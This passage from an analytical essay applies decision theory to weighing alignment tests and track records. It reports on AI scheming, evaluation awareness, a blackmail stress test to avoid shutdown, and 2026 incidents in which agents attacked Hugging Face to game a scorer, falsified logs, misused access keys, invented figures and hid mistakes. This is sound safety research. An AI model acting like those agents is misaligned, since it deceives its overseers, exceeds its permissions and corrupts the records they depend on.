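If the sensitivity is only 60 per cent, 80 hostile AIs get a clean result instead of 20. The developer's credence in hostility after a clean result is then 80/800, or 10 per cent. That is half what it was before the test but still above 1/16, so the developer plays cautiously whatever the result, and the test is worth nothing.

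For a developer that starts out cautious, the value of a test with sensitivity s and false-alarm rate f is

**(1 − p)(1 − f)G − p(1 − s)L**

or zero if this is negative. In the example, the first term is 4.32 and the second is 18(1 − s). They are equal when s is 76 per cent, which is the break-even sensitivity. At that point, a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 0.24/0.9, or 4/15, which is just enough to bring odds of 1 to 4 down to the switching point.

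The formula also gives more weight to sensitivity than to the false-alarm rate. Raising the sensitivity by ten percentage points adds 1.8 to the value of a useful test, while lowering the false-alarm rate by ten points adds only 0.48. A developer that can adjust how readily its test flags an AI should therefore accept many false alarms to miss fewer hostile AIs. With a sensitivity of 90 per cent, the test would be worth something even if it flagged 60 per cent of aligned AIs. Raiffa and Schlaifer complained that statisticians regard cut-offs such as 5 and 95 per cent with "superstitious awe", and such conventional standards of accuracy are no guide here.

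A test too weak to justify trusting an AI can still give a developer that already trusts its AI good reason to stop. That developer would cooperate after a clean result anyway, so only a flag can change its choice. The test is worth **psL − (1 − p)fG**, or zero if this is negative. At a credence of 5 per cent, the test with 60 per cent sensitivity that was useless to the cautious developer is worth 2.7 − 0.57, or 2.13. The break-even sensitivity is only about 13 per cent, because catching even a few hostile AIs avoids a large loss.

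### A middle strategy makes weaker evidence useful

The developer could also use equilibrium play, which gains 3 over caution with an aligned AI and loses 30 with a hostile one. Its switching credence is therefore 1/11, so the developer can move to it on weaker evidence. At a 20 per cent credence that the AI is hostile and a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, equilibrium play after a clean result has an expected gain of 2.16 and an expected loss of 6(1 − s), where s is the test's sensitivity. The break-even sensitivity falls from 76 to 64 per cent.

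| Sensitivity | Credence in hostility after a clean result | Value with two strategies | Value with three strategies |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 60% | 10.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 7.7% | 0 | 0.36 |
| 80% | 5.3% | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| 90% | 2.7% | 2.52 | 2.52 |
| 100% | 0% | 4.32 | 4.32 |

Above a sensitivity of 82 per cent, a clean result justifies full cooperation, and the middle strategy has no advantage. Between 64 and 82 per cent, the developer does best to relax its supervision after a clean result but not end it.

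A middle strategy can make evidence less valuable, because it can raise what the developer earns without evidence. At a credence of 1/16, equilibrium play with no evidence earns 0.94 more than either alternative, so perfect information can add only 4.69, instead of the 5.63 it could add without the middle strategy.

### Which types the evidence separates

With three types of AI, the value of a test also depends on which types it separates. Suppose the developer's credences are 0.7 for aligned, 0.2 for partly opposed and 0.1 for hostile. Without more evidence, caution is the best strategy and has an expected payoff of 3.4. The developer could learn:

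- *The exact type.* It would cooperate with an aligned AI, use equilibrium play with a partly opposed one and be cautious with a hostile one. The expected payoff is 8.2, so the information is worth 4.8.
- *Only whether the AI is aligned.* It would cooperate if so. Otherwise the chance of hostility is one in three, and it would be cautious. The expected payoff is 7.6, so the information is worth 4.2.
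- *Only whether the AI is hostile.* It would be cautious if so. Otherwise it would use equilibrium play, since two in nine of the remaining AIs are partly opposed and cooperation would be too risky. The expected payoff is 6.1, so the information is worth 2.7.

Learning whether the AI is aligned is worth more because alignment is the most likely answer and cooperation is the most profitable response to it. The order reverses if the credences are 0.3 for aligned, 0.6 for partly opposed and 0.1 for hostile. Learning whether the AI is hostile is still worth 2.7, but learning whether it is aligned is worth only 1.8. Most of the possible gain then comes from using equilibrium play with partly opposed AIs, and the developer can't safely do that until it has ruled out hostility.

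These values can't be added together. In the first case, the two partial answers are worth 4.2 and 2.7 separately, but together they reveal the exact type, which is worth only 4.8. A developer that already knows whether its AI is aligned would gain only 0.6 more from learning whether it is hostile. So the developer should estimate the value of a new test given the evidence it already has.

### When one test is better than another for everyone

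The value of a test depends on the developer's credences and payoffs, but some tests are better than others for any credences and payoffs. Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) defines an experiment by the probability of each result under each hypothesis. It calls one experiment more informative than another if, in every decision problem, it lets a decision-maker achieve any pattern of expected losses that the other allows.

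*Blackwell's theorem* gives a simple way to check this. One experiment is more informative than another exactly when someone who sees only the first experiment's result could imitate the second by adding random noise. Economists call the second experiment a *garbling* of the first. The easier direction of the theorem holds because, as QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* points out, a person with the better signal can always throw information away and so do at least as well as someone with the worse one. Blackwell's 1951 paper proved the harder direction for two hypotheses, and he later extended it to more.

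The test with 90 per cent sensitivity is more informative than the one with 60 per cent sensitivity and the same 10 per cent false-alarm rate. The developer could imitate the weaker test by keeping a random 66.25 per cent of the stronger test's flags and flagging a random 3.75 per cent of its clean results. The altered test would flag 60 per cent of hostile AIs and 10 per cent of aligned ones, just as the weaker test does, so no developer should prefer the weaker test at the same price.

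Many pairs of tests have no such ranking. A test that catches 60 per cent of hostile AIs and never flags an aligned one gives conclusive flags, unlike the 90 per cent test, but its clean results are less reassuring. If cautious and cooperative play are the only options, the 90 per cent test is worth 2.52 to a developer with a credence of 20 per cent that the AI is hostile, and the other test is worth nothing. At a credence of 1 per cent, the 90 per cent test is worth only 0.22, because most of its flags are false alarms, while the test without false alarms is worth 0.54. Neither test is more accurate in general, and which one is worth more depends on what the developer would do without either.

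Blackwell's definition also implies that a result's label doesn't matter. In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, an agent gives rain a 60 per cent chance whenever it is going to rain and a 40 per cent chance whenever it isn't. The agent is badly underconfident, but anyone who knows this pattern can predict the weather perfectly from its forecasts. An "alignment score" of 0.6 could likewise be conclusive evidence or no evidence at all, depending on how often aligned and misaligned AIs get that score. The developer has to know those rates, and how well anyone can measure them for real methods is an empirical question.

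Blackwell showed that if one experiment is more informative than another, it also allows a worst-case expected loss at least as low in every decision problem. A developer that looks only at worst cases would therefore not rank the two differently. *Informativeness of Experiments for min max and max min Decision Rules* (2011) extends the theorem to maxmin choice. But a strict maxmin developer would put no value on any of the tests discussed here. Its worst case is that the AI is hostile, and even perfect information leaves the payoff in that case at 0. Evidence about an AI's goals is worth gathering in this example only if the developer gives some weight to the possibility that the news will be good.

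### Repeated tests and what they cost

If test results are independent given the AI's type, two weak tests can be useful together even if neither is useful alone. On the 60 per cent test, 81 per cent of aligned AIs and 16 per cent of hostile ones get two clean results. The likelihood ratio is about 0.2, low enough for a developer who initially saw a 20 per cent chance of hostility to cooperate. The pair is worth 1.01, although each test alone is worth nothing.

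Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose instead that a third of hostile AIs behave exactly as aligned ones do on this test, while the rest get a clean result only 15 per cent of the time. The sensitivity of a single test is still 60 per cent, but 28.5 per cent of hostile AIs now get two clean results. That makes the likelihood ratio 0.35. A developer choosing between caution and cooperation needs 4/15, so the pair is worth nothing to it. More repetitions won't help, because they can expose only the other two thirds of hostile AIs, and the likelihood ratio can never fall below one third. The developer would do better to look for a different kind of test, one that can tell the remaining third from aligned AIs.

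A developer that sees only the total number of clean results could easily overestimate how much evidence they provide. A hundred prompts that all probe for the same trick may provide little more evidence than ten, and two evaluations from different teams may miss the same misaligned AIs. To see whether a second test adds anything, the developer should ask how often it catches misaligned AIs that passed the first. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) describes an extreme case for AIs that can sometimes recognise tests, in which a misaligned AI always behaves well in testing but may misbehave afterwards, so adding tests makes no difference.

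Even independent tests have diminishing returns. For a developer at 20 per cent, one run of the 90 per cent test is worth 2.52, two are worth 3.71 and three are worth 4.16. Raiffa and Schlaifer call the value of an experiment minus its expected cost the *expected net gain of sampling*. If each run costs 1, the net gains are 1.52, 1.71 and 1.16, so the developer should plan on two runs. It should also wait for the first result before deciding whether to do the second. If the first run flags the AI, the developer can stop, because a clean second result would only return the credence to 20 per cent. Stopping in that case cuts the average cost of the two-run plan from 2 to 1.74.

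Raiffa and Schlaifer also derived a rule for when to stop considering larger experiments. Additional testing can never be worth more than the loss the developer still expects from choosing wrongly. Perfect information is worth 4.8 and one run is worth 2.52, so the expected loss after one run is 2.28. A larger experiment that costs over 2.28 more than one run is therefore not worth doing, however good the extra tests are.

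The cost of a test can be measured in money or in another unit, as long as costs and payoffs are on a common scale and can be added. Raiffa and Schlaifer imagine the director of a clinic who measures both the benefit of a new drug and the cost of further trials by the number of patients cured. They would price a serious administrative annoyance by asking how much the decision-maker would pay to avoid it. For an AI developer, the cost of a month's delay includes the useful work that an aligned AI would have done in that month.

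A developer might also accept a worse AI to get better evidence about it. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* considers a trade-off between an AI's expected alignment and its interpretability, meaning how widely the designer's beliefs about the AI's bias are spread. Suppose, with the payoffs in the table, that one training method produces a hostile AI 10 per cent of the time and that no test can identify the hostile ones. If equilibrium play is unavailable, the developer must be cautious and averages 3.6. Another method produces a hostile AI 20 per cent of the time, but the 90 per cent test works on its AIs. The developer then averages 5.72, with 3.2 from caution and 2.52 from the test. If the test costs less than 2.12, the developer should choose the second method, even though it is twice as likely to produce a hostile AI.

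Rules that require evidence before action can make the evidence look more valuable than it is. Vaniver describes work by Kleinmuntz and Willis on detailed terrorism risk assessments for sites in California. Experts had already given rough risk estimates, which made the right choice obvious for many sites. The most valuable assessment of a single site was worth only $1.1 million, although the worst attack considered would have cost $6 billion. When the analysts assumed no site could get protection without a detailed assessment, the maximum value rose to $840 million, but most of that was the value of the protection.

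The same thing can happen with audits of AI. At a credence of 1 per cent, a developer choosing between caution and cooperation should cooperate even without an audit, and a perfect audit is worth 0.9. If company policy forbids cooperation without an audit, the audit seems to be worth 5.94. The other 5.04 is the benefit of cooperating, which the developer could have had without an audit if the policy had allowed it.

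### Free evidence

If a test is free, the developer should apparently always run it. The statistician I. J. Good published a proof of this in 1967. By *Good's theorem*, the expected payoff of choosing after seeing free evidence is never lower than that of choosing without it, and is higher if there is any chance that the evidence will change the choice. Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in the 1920s in notes that he never published, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, identifies another early version in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

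The proof, as Skyrms presents it in *The Value of Knowledge*, depends on the order of two operations. Let g(k, j) be the expected payoff of strategy j when the result is k, multiplied by the probability of k. A developer that chooses now must use one strategy for every result, so it adds up g over the results for each strategy and picks the highest total. A developer that waits can pick the best strategy for each result separately and then add up the payoffs:

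**Σₖ maxⱼ g(k, j) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ g(k, j)**

The left side can't be smaller, because the developer that waits is free to pick the same strategy every time.

Skyrms shows that the theorem also holds when an experience shifts a person's credences without establishing any particular fact, such as that an AI passed a test. This might happen when a researcher studies an AI's internal computations for a week and comes away more worried. The person must regard the coming change of mind as genuine learning, which implies that their credence now equals the average of the credences they expect to have afterwards, weighted by probability. So if a developer expects an audit to lower its credence in hostility on average, that credence should already be lower. In the worked example, the 90 per cent test has a 74 per cent chance of lowering the credence in hostility to 2.7 per cent and a 26 per cent chance of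 raising it to 69 per cent, which averages to the original 20 per cent.

The theorem assumes that the developer will respond well to what it learns. Skyrms gives the counterexample of a compulsive loser who draws the right conclusion from an experiment and then picks the worst option. Developers can make a milder form of this mistake. The 60 per cent test is harmless to a developer that knows when to ignore it. But if a developer at a credence of 20 per cent cooperates with every AI that gets a clean result, it gains 4.32 and loses 7.2 on average, which leaves it 2.88 worse off than if it had never run the test.

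The theorem also requires the developer to have precise credences. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that it does not hold for people with imprecise credences, at least under the plausible theories of how such people should choose.

Good's proof assumes a single decision-maker and a world that isn't changed by looking at it. Skyrms illustrates the second condition with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check that it is. Wheeler reports a standard defence of the theorem, that apparent exceptions involve a hidden cost of learning. On that view, the burnt match is a cost of the test. But Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the theorem's conclusion clearly false.

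Skyrms also describes a case in which gathering the evidence destroys nothing, but someone has already acted on a prediction of the decision-maker's choice. In Newcomb's problem, a person can take either an opaque box alone or that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. An experimenter whose predictions are usually right has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if she predicted that the person would take it alone. Some philosophers hold that people should judge an act by what it indicates about the world, and so recommend taking only the opaque box. But someone who follows this advice would refuse a free look inside it, because after looking they would take both boxes whatever they saw, and being about to do that would be a sign that the opaque box was empty.

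An AI that knows its developer is testing it can break both conditions, because it makes its own decisions and the test may change how it behaves.

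## What evaluations and track records reveal about goals

The examples so far used tests with known pass rates. Developers don't have pass rates for tests of real AIs' goals, because measuring them would require a collection of AIs already known to be aligned or misaligned. They have to estimate how each type would behave, and they can do this more confidently for bad behaviour than for good.

An aligned AI has no reason to sabotage its developer's code, so sabotage is strong evidence of misalignment. Honest work is only weak evidence of alignment, because a misaligned AI may also do it, perhaps to win more projects or because it has had no opportunity for sabotage worth taking. Suppose a misaligned AI misbehaves once in 1,000 tasks and an aligned AI never does. One discovered act of misconduct then raises the credence in misalignment from 20 per cent to certainty, while one clean task, with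 a likelihood ratio of 0.999, lowers it only to 19.98 per cent.

The imbalance has to exist because a developer's present credence equals the average of the credences it expects to have later. If rare bad news would raise the credence a lot, common good news can lower it only slightly, but it must lower it somewhat. In *Testing for Scheming with Model Deletion*, Guive applies this to *scheming*, the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals. Looking for signs of scheming inside an AI and finding none has to be some evidence against scheming, though it may not be much.

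### A clean track record

If a misaligned AI misbehaves with probability r on each task, and an aligned AI never does, n clean tasks have a likelihood ratio of (1 − r)ⁿ. A developer that starts at 20 per cent and can choose only between caution and cooperation needs a ratio of 4/15 to reach its switching credence of 1/16. With r at one in 1,000, it needs

**n = ln(4/15) / ln(0.999) ≈ 1,322 clean tasks**

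The number of clean tasks a developer needs to see is inversely proportional to r, the rate at which the AI misbehaves. If the AI misbehaves once in 10,000 tasks, the developer needs about 13,200 clean tasks. If the developer misses half of the misconduct, it needs twice as many.

Some misaligned AIs would not misbehave at all during the record because they would wait for a better moment. If w is the share of the credence in misalignment that falls on such AIs, the likelihood ratio of a clean record becomes

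**w + (1 − w)(1 − r)ⁿ**

As with a repeated test that some hostile AIs always pass, the ratio can never fall below w, however long the record.

| Share of misaligned AIs that would wait | Clean tasks needed to reach 1/16 |
|---:|---:|
| 0% | 1,322 |
| 10% | 1,686 |
| 20% | 2,484 |
| 25% | 3,805 |
| 27% or more | no number is enough |

The exact limit is 4/15, or 26.7 per cent. In absolute terms, a developer whose initial credence in a patient, misaligned AI is above about 5.3 per cent will never reach 1/16 by watching the AI work.

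The developer can move from caution to equilibrium play at a lower credence, 1/11. Reaching it takes 916 clean tasks if no misaligned AIs would wait, and is possible as long as no more than 40 per cent would. Moving from there to full cooperation takes 1,609 clean tasks in total, and is impossible if more than 20 per cent would wait.

Even without patient AIs, the developer has to guess r, and uncertainty about r makes a clean record weaker evidence. Suppose a misaligned AI is equally likely to misbehave once in 100 tasks or once in 10,000. That averages about five acts of misconduct per 1,000 tasks, five times the rate in the first example. Yet 1,322 clean tasks now lower the credence only to about 10 per cent, because they rule out the careless version but are only weak evidence against the careful one. The developer would need almost 6,300 clean tasks to reach the same credence as in the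 first example.

The tasks also have to resemble the ones for which the developer wants to trust the AI. Summarizing a thousand meetings gives an AI no chance to steal computing time, so a clean record on that work has a likelihood ratio close to 1 on whether the AI would steal computing time if it could. A new model starts a new record, and its predecessor's record counts only to the extent that the two models are likely to share goals.

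Real work does have an advantage over tests because it contains situations nobody thought to test. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, argues that some failures will appear only once the public is using a model. OpenAI met such failures earlier, while its own staff were making limited use of a model trained for long-running tasks. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company's evaluations before deployment had missed several new kinds of failure, and that it paused access and built new evaluations from what it had seen. The earlier clean results had provided almost no evidence about whether the model would fail in those ways.

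### Searching for bad behaviour

A developer can try to provoke misconduct instead of waiting for it. In *behavioural red-teaming*, testers look for inputs that make the AI do something very bad, such as copying itself to an outside computer when it seems to have the chance. Buck Shlegeris argues in Redwood Research's *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence that models aren't scheming* that this method may well expose a scheming AI but can't do much to show that an AI isn't scheming.

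Shlegeris imagines a developer that thinks there is a 20 per cent chance its model is scheming. The developer wants a procedure that would block 95 per cent of scheming models and only 10 per cent of the others. An innocent model would then be 18 times as likely to pass as a schemer, which Shlegeris rounds to 20. He thinks red-teaming might achieve a factor of 2, but that even 10 would be very hard. A method that gives the right answer 90 per cent of the time achieves a factor of only 9.

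These factors correspond to likelihood ratios of 1/2, 1/9 and 1/20 for a clean result. Starting from 20 per cent, they lower the credence to about 11, 2.7 and 1.2 per cent. Whether a factor of 20 is necessary depends on the stakes. A factor that large would justify cooperation even if the loss from trusting a schemer were almost 80 times the gain from trusting an innocent model. With the payoff table's ratio of 15, a factor of 3.75 is enough. A factor of 2 is too small to justify cooperation at that ratio, and is also below the 2.5 the developer would need to move from caution to equilibrium play.

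Shlegeris is pessimistic about passes because a schemer could look innocent in several ways. It might misbehave only in situations too elaborate for testers to fake, such as a very long working session full of recent research and results of its own experiments. Or it might misbehave on a small, arbitrary fraction of inputs. Shlegeris suggests that a developer could test perhaps 0.1 per cent as many inputs as the model will meet in use. If that means 1,000 tests for a million uses, a model that misbehaves on one input in 100,000 has a 99 per cent chance of passing every test, but will misbehave about ten times in use. This second strategy works even if the model can't tell tests from real work. It fails if the model will get only a few chances to do serious damage, because misbehaving so rarely would mean missing most of them.

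Developers often train models to resist manipulation, using artificial examples like those in tests. A schemer might learn from this training to be careful whenever an input looks artificial, so passing later tests would be weaker evidence about its goals.

Searching harder doesn't solve the problem, because current models behave badly on some inputs whatever their goals are, and a powerful enough automated search will find those inputs. The developer doesn't know how many to expect from an innocent model, so it can't tell whether a discovery, such as a faulty piece of code, is a sign of scheming or confusion. Shlegeris concludes that red-teaming deserves some effort, but that a developer in a hurry should put three times as much effort into restricting and monitoring its AI.

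The researcher Tom Davidson is more hopeful. In a comment on the Alignment Forum, Davidson expects evidence of scheming to turn up if scheming exists. If weak schemers behave well to avoid detection, developers can use their labour to design better tests for the next generation. A later model would need to be much smarter than its predecessors to defeat tests they had thought about at length. Davidson also argues in *All of Tom Davidson's Comments + Replies* that real scheming would be systematic. If researchers caught an AI in one bad act, they could vary the details of the situation, and the behaviour should persist wherever the AI had an opportunity to seize power.

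One objection in that exchange is that an AI playing a villain would be just as persistent, while a schemer trying to avoid detection might be inconsistent on purpose. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research asked whether the variations would count as independent evidence or as one case repeated. He still put the chance of convincing the key people within a month at about 60 per cent, if the company had prepared a plan for studying a captured AI and put over a fifth of its research resources into it.

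The disagreement matters most for what it implies about w. If aligned AIs always pass, a test can reach a factor of 2 only if at most half of misaligned AIs would pass too, and a factor of 20 only if at most 5 per cent would. Davidson's argument implies that a sustained programme of tests would leave few schemers unexposed, while Shlegeris's implies that many could remain. The payoff table puts the boundary at 27 per cent, and no experiment has yet shown which side real AIs fall on. Davidson's plan also requires AIs that may be scheming to do honest work on catching schemers.

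How present models reason also provides evidence. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* gives one researcher's estimate of the probability that the first AIs able to speed up alignment research tenfold will be schemers. The estimate is about 15 per cent, down from the roughly 25 per cent the researcher guesses they would have given in 2022. Part of the argument concerns *reward hacking*, in which an AI gets a high score by means its developer did not intend. This can teach an AI bad habits, but most of the kinds seen so far do not particularly favour scheming. The fall from 25 to 15 per cent implies a combined likelihood ratio of about 0.53, which roughly halves the odds of scheming and is close to the factor of 2 that Shlegeris thinks red-teaming could provide.

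### What a provoked result shows

A likelihood ratio compares how probable a result is under two hypotheses, and many evaluations measure only one of those probabilities. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave AI models access to the emails of a fictional user who planned to shut them down and was having an affair. Every model tested tried to obstruct the plan, and Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, said in Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* that when a model found a harmless way out, such as emailing the chief executive, the researchers edited the story to close it off, and repeated this until the harmful option was the best one left.

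When a model does harm in a high-pressure evaluation, the developer learns that it will do harm under enough pressure. To use this as evidence about the model's goals, the developer must also know how often an aligned AI would do the same in that scenario. If the pressure would make every AI misbehave, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the result is not evidence about the model's goals.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), argues more broadly that many scheming evaluations rely on anecdotes, lack hypotheses and control conditions, and attract exaggerated interpretations. It compares them with studies from the 1970s in which researchers, excited by the prospect of talking to apes, read too much into anecdotes about sign language. A control condition might repeat the email scenario without any threat of shutdown. If the model threatened the user just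 as often, self-protection would be a poor explanation.

In replies reported by Transformer, the researchers defended the purpose of the tests more than the conclusions others drew from them. Lynch wanted a demonstration that would be "as shockingly harmful as possible", to educate people about the risks, and noted that the models could always have accepted being replaced. Evan Hubinger, who also worked on the blackmail study, said its presentation had made very clear that it was a stress test, not normal use. Greenblatt objected to being grouped with weaker work, since AISI itself had acknowledged the strong control condition in his 2024 paper on AIs that resist retraining. Sören Mindermann, who also worked on the blackmail study, accepted that the field needs better experimental design but thought AI is changing too fast for the field to do without quick, exploratory work.

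These replies are fair, but they don't supply the missing half of the ratio. The 2024 experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues comes closer because, as Carlsmith explains, it looked at what a model does with the motives it already has. Earlier tests by Meinke and colleagues gave models a goal, such as spreading renewable energy, and told them that nothing else mattered, so they measured whether a model *can* scheme when pushed. Carlsmith could sometimes make the model in Greenblatt's experiment switch between refusing a harmful request and complying with it by changing only a tag that said whether the user was on the free tier, so the tag had to be what made the difference.

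Capability tests can still provide evidence that an AI is not scheming. If it really tries to scheme when told to and cannot, it is unlikely to be scheming unprompted. Finding that an AI can scheme should raise our credence that it is scheming much less than finding that it is inclined to, because an AI with the ability may not want to use it.

An AI may also behave well because it has recognised the test. *Evaluation awareness*, an AI's ability to tell that it is being tested, lowers a test's sensitivity. Suppose that misaligned AIs recognise the earlier test, with its 90 per cent sensitivity and 10 per cent false-alarm rate, 30 per cent of the time and then behave perfectly. The sensitivity drops to 63 per cent, and a clean result lowers the credence from 20 per cent to only 9.3 per cent, instead of 2.7 per cent. That is just above 1/11, so the test has fallen below its break-even sensitivity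 and the developer should stay cautious whatever the result.

The same doubt affects attempts to train scheming away. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, trained models to read and reason about a set of safety principles before acting. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), brainai-pro's summary of the study, reports that covert actions became about 30 times rarer in some models. This is very good news if the training changed the models' goals, but the same drop could appear if the models only learned what a test for covert action looks like. The reduction alone is therefore not enough to work out a likelihood ratio. Researchers would also need to know how often the models recognised the tests before and after training, and how they behaved when they didn't.

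One way to measure how often a model recognises tests is to count how often its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before answering, mentions being tested. This gives a lower bound, since a model can recognise a test without writing that it has, and the bound may be getting looser. Fortune (2026) reports that when OpenAI evaluated GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, it found that the chain of thought had become substantially less informative about possible misbehaviour. A chain of thought that shows no sign of misbehaviour is therefore weaker evidence when it comes from Astra than when it comes from Astra's predecessor.

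### The attack on Hugging Face

Unplanned incidents are not open to the objection that researchers steered the AI into misbehaving. The largest so far happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models. About 1,200 AI agents that were meant to be isolated from each other began to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days to examine the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of their actions and reasoning.

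METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) suggests that the agents were mainly trying to score well. The test's designers estimate that the permitted method cannot break into 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs, though they hadn't intended this. Agents given impossible tasks looked for a way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, and less to steal the answers.

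This looks like reward hacking on a large scale, and reward hacking can also involve misaligned goals. An AI that wants a high score enough to attack another company for it has a goal that conflicts with its developer's, and is partly opposed in the sense used here. An innocent misunderstanding is unlikely, because METR found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been active for some time quickly joined in.

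Wanting a high score for itself doesn't fully explain what each agent did, either. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, and many were generally inclined to help their "peers". The sacrifice was often small, because agents that believed the scorer would disqualify them had little to lose. OpenAI had also trained its agents to work together in some situations, and one researcher suggested this as an explanation, but checking it was outside METR's remit.

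About 95 per cent of the agents involved in the attack were copies of a single research model, so the 533 agents are not 533 separate pieces of evidence about goals. Their number gives a good idea of how often that model behaves this way in that situation, but every copy has the same goals, whether those are aligned, partly opposed or hostile.

Whether the attack is also evidence of hostility depends on what a hostile AI would have done. Suppose, for illustration, that before the attack a developer's credences were 0.7 that the AI was aligned, 0.2 that it was partly opposed and 0.1 that it was hostile. Suppose also that an aligned AI would have had a 5 per cent chance of joining the attack, and a partly opposed one a 50 per cent chance. The table shows the credences after the attack under two assumptions about hostile AIs.

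| Chance that a hostile AI would have joined | Aligned | Partly opposed | Hostile | Best strategy |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 50% | 19% | 54% | 27% | Cautious play |
| 10% | 24% | 69% | 7% | Equilibrium play |

If a hostile AI would have joined the attack as readily as a partly opposed one, the developer should become much more worried that its AI is hostile. But a hostile AI might not have exposed itself for a benchmark score. In that case, the developer's credence in hostility falls from 10 to 7 per cent, and if it had been playing cautiously, it should switch to equilibrium play, even though it has just seen its AI attack another company.

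That conclusion is fragile. Equilibrium play works by making misconduct unprofitable, and these agents went to great lengths to get around the rules of their task, so its payoff with a partly opposed AI may be lower than the 6 in the payoff table. If it is below about 5, caution is again the better choice. The attack also showed that the agents' isolation was weaker than OpenAI had thought. This isn't evidence about their goals, because the isolation would have been just as weak around an aligned AI. But the developer should revise its estimates of the loss from trusting a misaligned AI and of how much protection caution provides.

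The agents' writing gives some support to the second row of the table. At least 20 per cent of the agents in the records showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions. In every case that METR saw, they were reasoning about how to deceive the automated scorer rather than people. They wrongly assumed that the scorer read these records. The agents were acting on beliefs about how they were being judged, in a test whose designers had not set out to study that.

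About 7 per cent of the records contained falsified entries. The ones METR found were all small, obvious experiments, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. This tampering matters for track records in general because any calculation based on the number of clean tasks assumes that the developer can trust the log, and an AI that can edit its log can make a bad record look clean.

METR's account of motives also has limits. Its three investigators had far too much text to read, so they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had supplied about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. METR noticed that the model tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and METR could not rule out deliberate deception. The investigators also could not question the main model, and the agreed scope left out how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would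 have done worse things in other circumstances. The missing information is directly relevant to telling a partly opposed AI from a hostile one. The Decoder reports that, shortly before the investigation began, METR had called on companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the motives behind the most serious.

### OpenAI's six reports

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026, contains six reports of misbehaviour by its models and rules for reporting more. The table sorts the reports by how strongly each one suggests that the model is not aligned. The weights are judgements, since nobody has measured how often an aligned AI would do any of these things.

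| What the AI did | Most likely explanation | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Told itself to hide mistakes from users | Mistakes that go unnoticed cost no reward | Well above 1 |
| Used somebody else's access key without permission, then invented the figures it couldn't find | Finishing the task mattered more than honesty | Well above 1 |
| Exchanged notes with other AIs during training | Shared notes improved its answers | Somewhat above 1 |
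| Put a user's file on the internet so that it could cite it | It misjudged what the user would allow | Slightly above 1 |
| Shared a spreadsheet with other agents through a public website | A fault kept them from reading each other's files | Close to 1 |
| Told itself to ignore its developer | Unknown | Cannot be given |

In the last case, which resembles the beginning of a rebellion, an unreleased model sometimes inserted unrelated instructions into the summaries it wrote for itself to continue long tasks. Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI "misalignment" incidents after Hugging Face breach* quotes a passage that included the line "You do not answer to corporations or governments." According to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*, OpenAI found 27 such summaries, called the behaviour extremely rare and saw no evident advantage in reward. Reward hacking is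 therefore a poor explanation. But we don't know how strongly the summaries suggest hostile goals, because an aligned AI would almost never write such a thing, and neither would a hostile AI with any sense of caution. The likelihood ratio is therefore one very small, unknown probability divided by another. The model may have been reproducing text that people write to make chatbots break their rules.

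OpenAI's monitoring also found instructions to conceal errors or misbehaviour in 2.15 per cent of the summaries it checked during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, and in 0.27 per cent during the training of GPT-6 Astra. If the monitoring was equally sensitive for both models, Astra concealed things about an eighth as often. But Astra's chain of thought has become less revealing, and its summaries may have too. If the monitoring therefore caught a smaller share of Astra's concealment, the real improvement is smaller and could be zero. Measuring it would require an estimate of how much the monitoring missed for each model.

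OpenAI discovered the rebellious summaries 22 days after they appeared, and the misuse of the access key after ten days. A record that looks clean today may therefore contain misconduct that nobody has found yet, so a developer should give recent tasks less weight than older ones. OpenAI also acknowledged that the note-sharing between AIs undermines the assumption that examples in training and evaluation are independent. If one agent passes a test and shares its notes, other agents may pass because of those notes.

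Incidents on US government websites make it harder to attribute the behaviour to hacking tests. Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up* reports that OpenAI's agents were trying to answer ordinary research questions, and that some used unauthorised methods when the usual ones failed. OpenAI found no sign that the agents had compromised the systems of the Securities and Exchange Commission, one of the agencies involved. As in most of the six reports, the agents pursued the goal they had been given but disregarded the limits on how to reach it. This is some evidence of partial opposition but very little evidence of hostility.

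None of these cases shows how common misbehaviour is, and ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* notes that OpenAI warned against reading them that way. The number of known incidents depends heavily on who publishes them. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 24 incidents from public sources, and 21 of them came from Anthropic's system cards, the documents that the company publishes about new models. A developer that judged alignment by these counts would conclude that Anthropic's models are the least aligned, when the company may only have reported more incidents.

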